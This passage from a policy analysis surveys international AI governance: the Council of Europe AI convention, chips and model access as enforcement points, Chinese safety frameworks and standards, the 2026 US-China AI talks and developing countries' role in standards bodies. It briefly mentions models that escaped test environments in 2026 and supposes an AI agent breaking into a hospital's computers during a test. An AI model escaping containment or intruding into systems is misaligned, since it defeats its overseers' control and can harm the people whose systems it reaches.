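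Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The nuclear example supports that estimate, since the IAEA opened in 1957 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only in 1970. Inspections can also miss things. IAEA inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret weapons programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had visited only the sites Iraq declared.

Neither proposal has reached official negotiations, although Norway, Finland and others asked UN members in their September 2026 statement to explore an institution with some of the same functions.

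### What the Council of Europe convention binds

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can join, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. Signing alone does not bind a country to the convention's obligations. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members.

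The convention requires countries that ratify it to ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks, offer people a way to complain, and consider whether some uses need a ban. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each country can either apply the same duties or address the risks in another way.

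Countries do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also mostly excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights. The convention would therefore have helped little with the models that escaped from test environments in 2026, and a developer could train a dangerous model and use it only internally without clearly being covered.

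The treaty is binding, but it doesn't name any technical standard, require the novice trial or set a threshold. Governments report on their progress to a conference of the parties, which cannot fine them, and no port, airline route or bank account depends on compliance. For now, the voluntary FATF recommendations put far more pressure on governments.

### Whether AI has a comparable point of control

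The four older regimes worked because companies needed something that complying countries controlled, whether a port, a route or a bank account. The two possible equivalents for frontier AI are advanced chips and access to the leading models.

Chips are the stronger candidate. Belfield reports that many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. By 2030 the biggest training run could need about 5 gigawatts, roughly the demand of a city of a million people.

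But unlike a ship, which has to return to port, a chip keeps working for years after delivery. If a country obtained its chips and then stopped enforcing its safety law, the others could refuse only future sales, unless the chips had features for monitoring or disabling them. The proposal also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous computing power. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to spread training over many small sites, would weaken it.

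Access to models is easier to withdraw, as Anthropic's customers found when Fable 5 went offline in June 2026. The United States could reserve early access for countries that require proper testing, which would turn the "trusted partners" idea into an incentive for regulation. This would put pressure on countries that use American models, but very little on those with capable developers of their own. It would not work for open-weight models either.

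Whoever controls access also has to accept the standard first. American and British regulators agreed on capital rules for their own banks before other countries came under pressure to follow, and the United States already had a strict aviation regulator when it began grading foreign ones. The United States controls much of the access to frontier AI but has no binding federal safety standard for it. If it demanded that India or Brazil pass a testing law, it would look hypocritical, and they could reasonably suspect it of trying to protect American companies. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea also control important parts of the chip supply chain, so a chip agreement would need their cooperation.

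Inspectors also need something definite to check. A port official can ask for a certificate and a bank supervisor can calculate a ratio, but AI inspectors would have no equivalent yet. An international body could start with simpler evidence, such as whether a country has a regulator with the power to see test results and stop a release. Aviation assessments similarly grade governments instead of testing every aircraft.

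Even the fastest of the four regimes took nine years. Developers release new frontier models several times a year, so governments that want a similar system would have to start with the standards and control points they have now and correct them as they go. The safety management code, the Basel Committee and the American aviation checks all began only after a disaster. The best argument for starting early with AI is that the first disaster could be much larger than the ferry capsizing that led to the safety management code.

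## China and countries outside the allied group

Chinese developers make many of the leading open-weight models, and border inspections cannot stop people from downloading them. A safety standard that begins among allies will therefore become global only if China and many poorer countries choose to use it.

### China in the standards bodies

In a 2021 plan, the Chinese government aimed to help write more international standards and to adopt at least 85% of existing ones as national standards by 2025. In 2024, China adopted ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, without changing its content.

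The American national body runs SC 42's secretariat, while Chinese experts lead its working group on computing methods. They also led work on a standard for knowledge engineering, which means organising knowledge so that software can use it. Neither subject has much to do with testing for dangerous capabilities.

China has been more influential in United Nations bodies. Capelouto (2026) reports in *Token diplomacy* that Chinese firms helped shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance, which many developing countries have adopted. A country that adopts such a standard may also adopt its drafters' assumptions about what the police should be able to record. China also led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, which all the major car-making powers backed.

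At the ITU's summit in July 2026, a Chinese government research institute invited organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and capacity for testing AI models, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The signatories of the Paris Declaration want a public repository for much the same purpose.

### Chinese safety frameworks and company promises

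China's national cybersecurity standards committee published a voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. It covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control, so its list of dangers resembles those in Western texts.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei and Zhipu AI, signed safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models before release, protect data and be more open about how their models work. These commitments are similar to those American companies made to the White House in 2023, and neither set includes thresholds. Zhipu AI had agreed to set thresholds when it joined the Seoul commitments, but it did not publish a framework by the February 2025 deadline.

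The most detailed Chinese text on frontier risk is a July 2025 framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that no model should cross. The laboratory tested recent Chinese and foreign models and found that none crossed a red line, but it could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. Several Western companies reached a similar conclusion about their own models that year.

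China also has a numerical pass mark in a standard that regulators use, which the Western frontier texts lack. Companies must pass a security assessment before they offer generative AI to the Chinese public. Under the national standard for these services, a tester draws at least 1,000 questions from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of harmless ones.

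These tests mostly cover content, such as political material the state forbids, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A model could pass with 100 bad answers out of 1,000, which would be far too lenient for questions about weapons. Still, the standard shows that a committee can set a pass mark when a government wants one and is ready to enforce it.

| Text | Weapons and loss of control | Limit on the model | Legal force |
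|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese government framework | Covered | No numerical limit | Voluntary |
| Chinese industry commitments | Only in general terms | None | Voluntary |
| Shanghai framework | Covered | Red lines that its authors set | Voluntary |
| Chinese generative AI standard | Mostly not covered | 90% of answers acceptable | Supports a mandatory assessment |
| Seoul commitments | Severe risks, which each company identifies | Each company sets its own | Voluntary |
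| EU code of practice | Covered | Each company sets its own, and the AI Office can object | One way to comply with a binding law |

Chinese and Western developers' commitments differ less in wording than in the published evidence that companies are keeping them. Western frontier developers usually publish long safety reports with their models, while Chinese developers have tended to publish much less. Outsiders would therefore find it hard to check whether a Chinese company had done the red-teaming it promised.

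### The World AI Cooperation Organization

On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental body based there. Its tasks are to promote international cooperation and global governance, keep AI development safe and fair, and spread its benefits. The Chinese foreign ministry says the proposal reflects the aspirations of the Global South, meaning mostly poorer countries outside the Western alliances.

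The United States is not a member of the new organisation. China Daily's account names no signatory apart from China, and none of the tasks it lists involves standards, testing or inspection. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that week, however, President Xi Jinping pledged to help align global rules and technical standards through the organisation, Capelouto reports.

He could mean that the members would agree on their positions before votes in ISO, as allied governments already do. If a third of them had votes in SC 42 and used them together, they could block a typical draft. He could also mean that the organisation would publish its own standards, which would take committees and testing experts that it does not yet seem to have. Capelouto cites the analyst Kyle Chan, who thinks China's AI diplomacy is symbolically important but lacks substance.

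China offers cheap open models and training in how to use them, and the founding agreement requires no painful commitments in return. For a poor country, these are probably much stronger reasons to join than standards are.

### The US-China talks of 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI. Their countries had held such talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024, and analysts disagree about what went wrong. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) write that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the conversation drifted to trade. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that both sides lacked technical expertise. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control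 the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The first session of the new dialogue took place in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. Before their main meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026) reported. The visit nevertheless produced two agreements on AI:

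- **A dialogue** on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.
- **A communication channel** through which the governments can tell each other about incidents.

The two governments announced these in almost the same words, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The main difference is that the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said both sides had agreed to use the term, while China's State Council called it "AI".

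A more serious gap is that nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted this in September in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). By 17 November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

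Suppose a Chinese company's AI agent broke into an American hospital's computers during a test. The company might not tell Chinese officials. If they found out, they would have to decide whether to report it, how quickly and in how much detail. OpenAI's proposed definition would at least give them a starting point.

Many governments would struggle to supply such a channel with information. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for frontier risks, using public information up to August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

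The talks moved closer to standards in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation to suppress AI. Three days earlier, his government had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips.

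Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 understanding beyond nuclear weapons, but it would not apply to tests before commercial release. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government appears to have published a shared test method or a definition of an incident.

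### Whether to write frontier standards with China

The US-led coalition that Amodei and Hassabis favoured at Evian could offer members models and chips in return for following its rules. It would also avoid showing China how American laboratories test their most dangerous systems. Anthropic took a similar approach when it gave about 150 organisations in 15 countries access to its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their cyber defences. None of them was Chinese, and Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

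MacCarthy and Schonander want a narrow technical exchange in which officials and experts would regularly compare how they test for and reduce the risks of cyberattacks, weapons misuse and serious reliability failures. Export controls, open-source policy and access to American models would stay off the agenda. Neither side would have to give anything up. The Carnegie scholar Matt Sheehan calls this working in "parallel", because each government adopts a precaution for its own reasons and does not wait for the other.

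This approach avoids the need for verification because there is no agreement to break. It may also serve American interests directly. Former US officials argue that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026).

Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants agreements that would somewhat constrain China's AI development and modestly limit American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, hopes for a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on cyber operations, biosecurity and the theft of models. MacCarthy and Schonander think both ideas need trust that does not exist yet.

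Even modest plans face a practical obstacle, according to Asia Society, because authority in both the US and China lies mostly with officials who can't test models rather than with the people who can. CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government but cannot stop a release, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. China also has no evaluator with clear authority. Weapons risks might be the easiest place to start, because neither government wants terrorists or other states to gain these capabilities. The US Energy Department has already been running classified tests of Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024.

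The case for fully including China is that risks cross borders easily. Qiao and colleagues, who include contributors from Huawei, Alibaba and the British standards body BSI, want countries to coordinate evaluations, checks on safety promises, and incident response. Open-weight models strengthen their argument. If nine developers' models raised novices' success rate at making a biological weapon by less than 15 percentage points, but a tenth developer released an open model that raised it by 40, an attacker would use the tenth model. A frontier standard would fail in the same way if Chinese developers ignored it.

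That argument is right about the long run, but it does not show that allies should wait. As long as American models are the most capable, rules among allies cover the most dangerous models first. A coalition that set its own limits could also share its test methods with Chinese experts if it kept the biological tasks secret. Technical exchange looks like the best use of the talks for now, though it has produced only announcements so far.

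### Countries that receive rules they did not write

According to the WTO, developing economies make up 38% of participants in AI standards work. That figure probably includes China, which counts as a developing country at the WTO, so it overstates how well the others are represented. Of SC 42's 39 participating members in 2024, only a few were low- or lower-middle-income countries, such as India and Kenya.

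Taking part in standards work is expensive. Suppose a country sends one expert to two meetings a year at $4,000 each, and the expert spends a quarter of a $40,000 job on the work. That costs $18,000 a year, or $63,000 over a project of three and a half years. This pays for work on a single standard, and SC 42 develops dozens at once. A large technology company could easily afford this, but a small standards agency might have to choose between working on AI standards and working on food safety standards. Online meetings save the airfare but still take the expert's time. ISO also offers cheaper kinds of membership, but these normally come without a vote.

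A country's absence from a standards committee can affect what the standard requires. If a committee required developers to monitor every user, for example, governments and small firms would lose the open-weight models they rely on, perhaps without having had a representative there to object. Experts from countries with less widely spoken languages are also the most likely to insist that developers test safeguards in those languages.

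Few other countries have the computing power to develop alternatives. The United States and China together hold about 90% of the capacity in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, according to a UN scientific panel whose report Tanner and colleagues summarise. The panel attributes the gap between countries to differences in both access and how much they can influence AI's development.

Many governments would rather not choose between the United States and China. Capelouto found officials in Geneva wary both of Chinese models and of depending on the United States. Tanzania is developing a national model that start-ups can build on with either Chinese or American technology, even though Chinese firms built the country's fibre network. The head of its technology commission said America "leads the pack" and China was catching up. Such countries have good reason to want one set of safety tests,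 because two sets would make them choose one or double their costs.

### The UN dialogue and the G20 statement

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. During the preparations, governments were the only group to rank building countries' skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups chose safety. Supporters of a standard for dangerous-capability tests may therefore have to offer training and laboratories with it to win poorer governments' support.

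Participants in a later discussion at Brookings disagreed about how much the Geneva meeting had achieved. More than one saw it as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI rules, while others found it abstract. The dialogue does not write standards and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN panel will continue for three years, but its chairs declined to recommend policies because they wanted to protect its role as a source of evidence.

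The G20 is a smaller forum that includes both the United States and China. On 2 September 2026, its innovation ministers issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies that covered standards, pro-innovation policy, skills, intellectual property and supply chains. A *Washington Examiner* opinion article, *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026), presents the statement as the beginnings of an American answer to the Shanghai organisation. That reading is odd, because China's own representatives accepted the text. The statement is useful because it shows that the two countries can still agree on wording about standards. But most of the poorest countries have no seat of their own in the G20, and it is much harder to agree on a test than on the importance of standards.

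Neither forum pays for anyone to attend SC 42. Funding experts' time, travel and translation would increase participation more than another declaration would, and NIST's 2024 plan already recommended some help of this kind.

### Gradual widening or rival standards

Allied standards could spread gradually. The clearest evidence is China's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001, which was written by a committee in which Western countries had great influence. The UN driving rules show that standards can also spread in the other direction. Chinese and Western frameworks increasingly list the same dangers, and Tanner and colleagues report that participants at Brookings saw similar convergence across international forums. Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa also joined the September statement by Norway, Finland and others within days.

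Some evidence also points to a split. China's organisation has 29 countries, while the American-led Pax Silica grew from 14 signatories to 24 in June 2026. A US State Department spokesperson told Capelouto that China's offers lead to dependency and "substandard Chinese technical standards". Even SC 42 could publish rival test methods as separate technical specifications.

An earlier dispute over wireless security is a precedent for such a contest. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI, instead of the one built into Wi-Fi. WAPI relied on a secret encryption method held by a few Chinese companies, and foreign manufacturers would have had to work with one of them. The United States objected, and China suspended the requirement in 2004. China then submitted WAPI to ISO and IEC, but in 2006 their national member bodies rejected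 it and approved a rival standard from the IEEE.

WAPI survived in China, where from about 2009 regulators approved phones with Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Apple and others therefore sold phones there that had both.

Secrecy hurt WAPI because other countries could not examine the standard they were supposed to adopt. The NSA's classified threshold for frontier models has the same drawback. But Wi-Fi also won because people wanted their devices to connect everywhere, which made it what Cihon calls a network standard. A developer gains no similar benefit from using the same biological weapons test as its rivals, so market pressure would do less to eliminate a competing safety standard. Rival tests could last for decades unless regulators in large markets accepted each other's results.

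A partial split between Chinese and Western standards still seems more likely than a complete one. China and the West already share vocabulary and management standards, and they could probably agree on how to report a test. They are much less likely to agree on a limit for dangerous capabilities, since the allies have not agreed on one themselves. As with WAPI, a developer that sold in both markets could run both tests, but a developer with a dangerous model might sell only where the test was easier.
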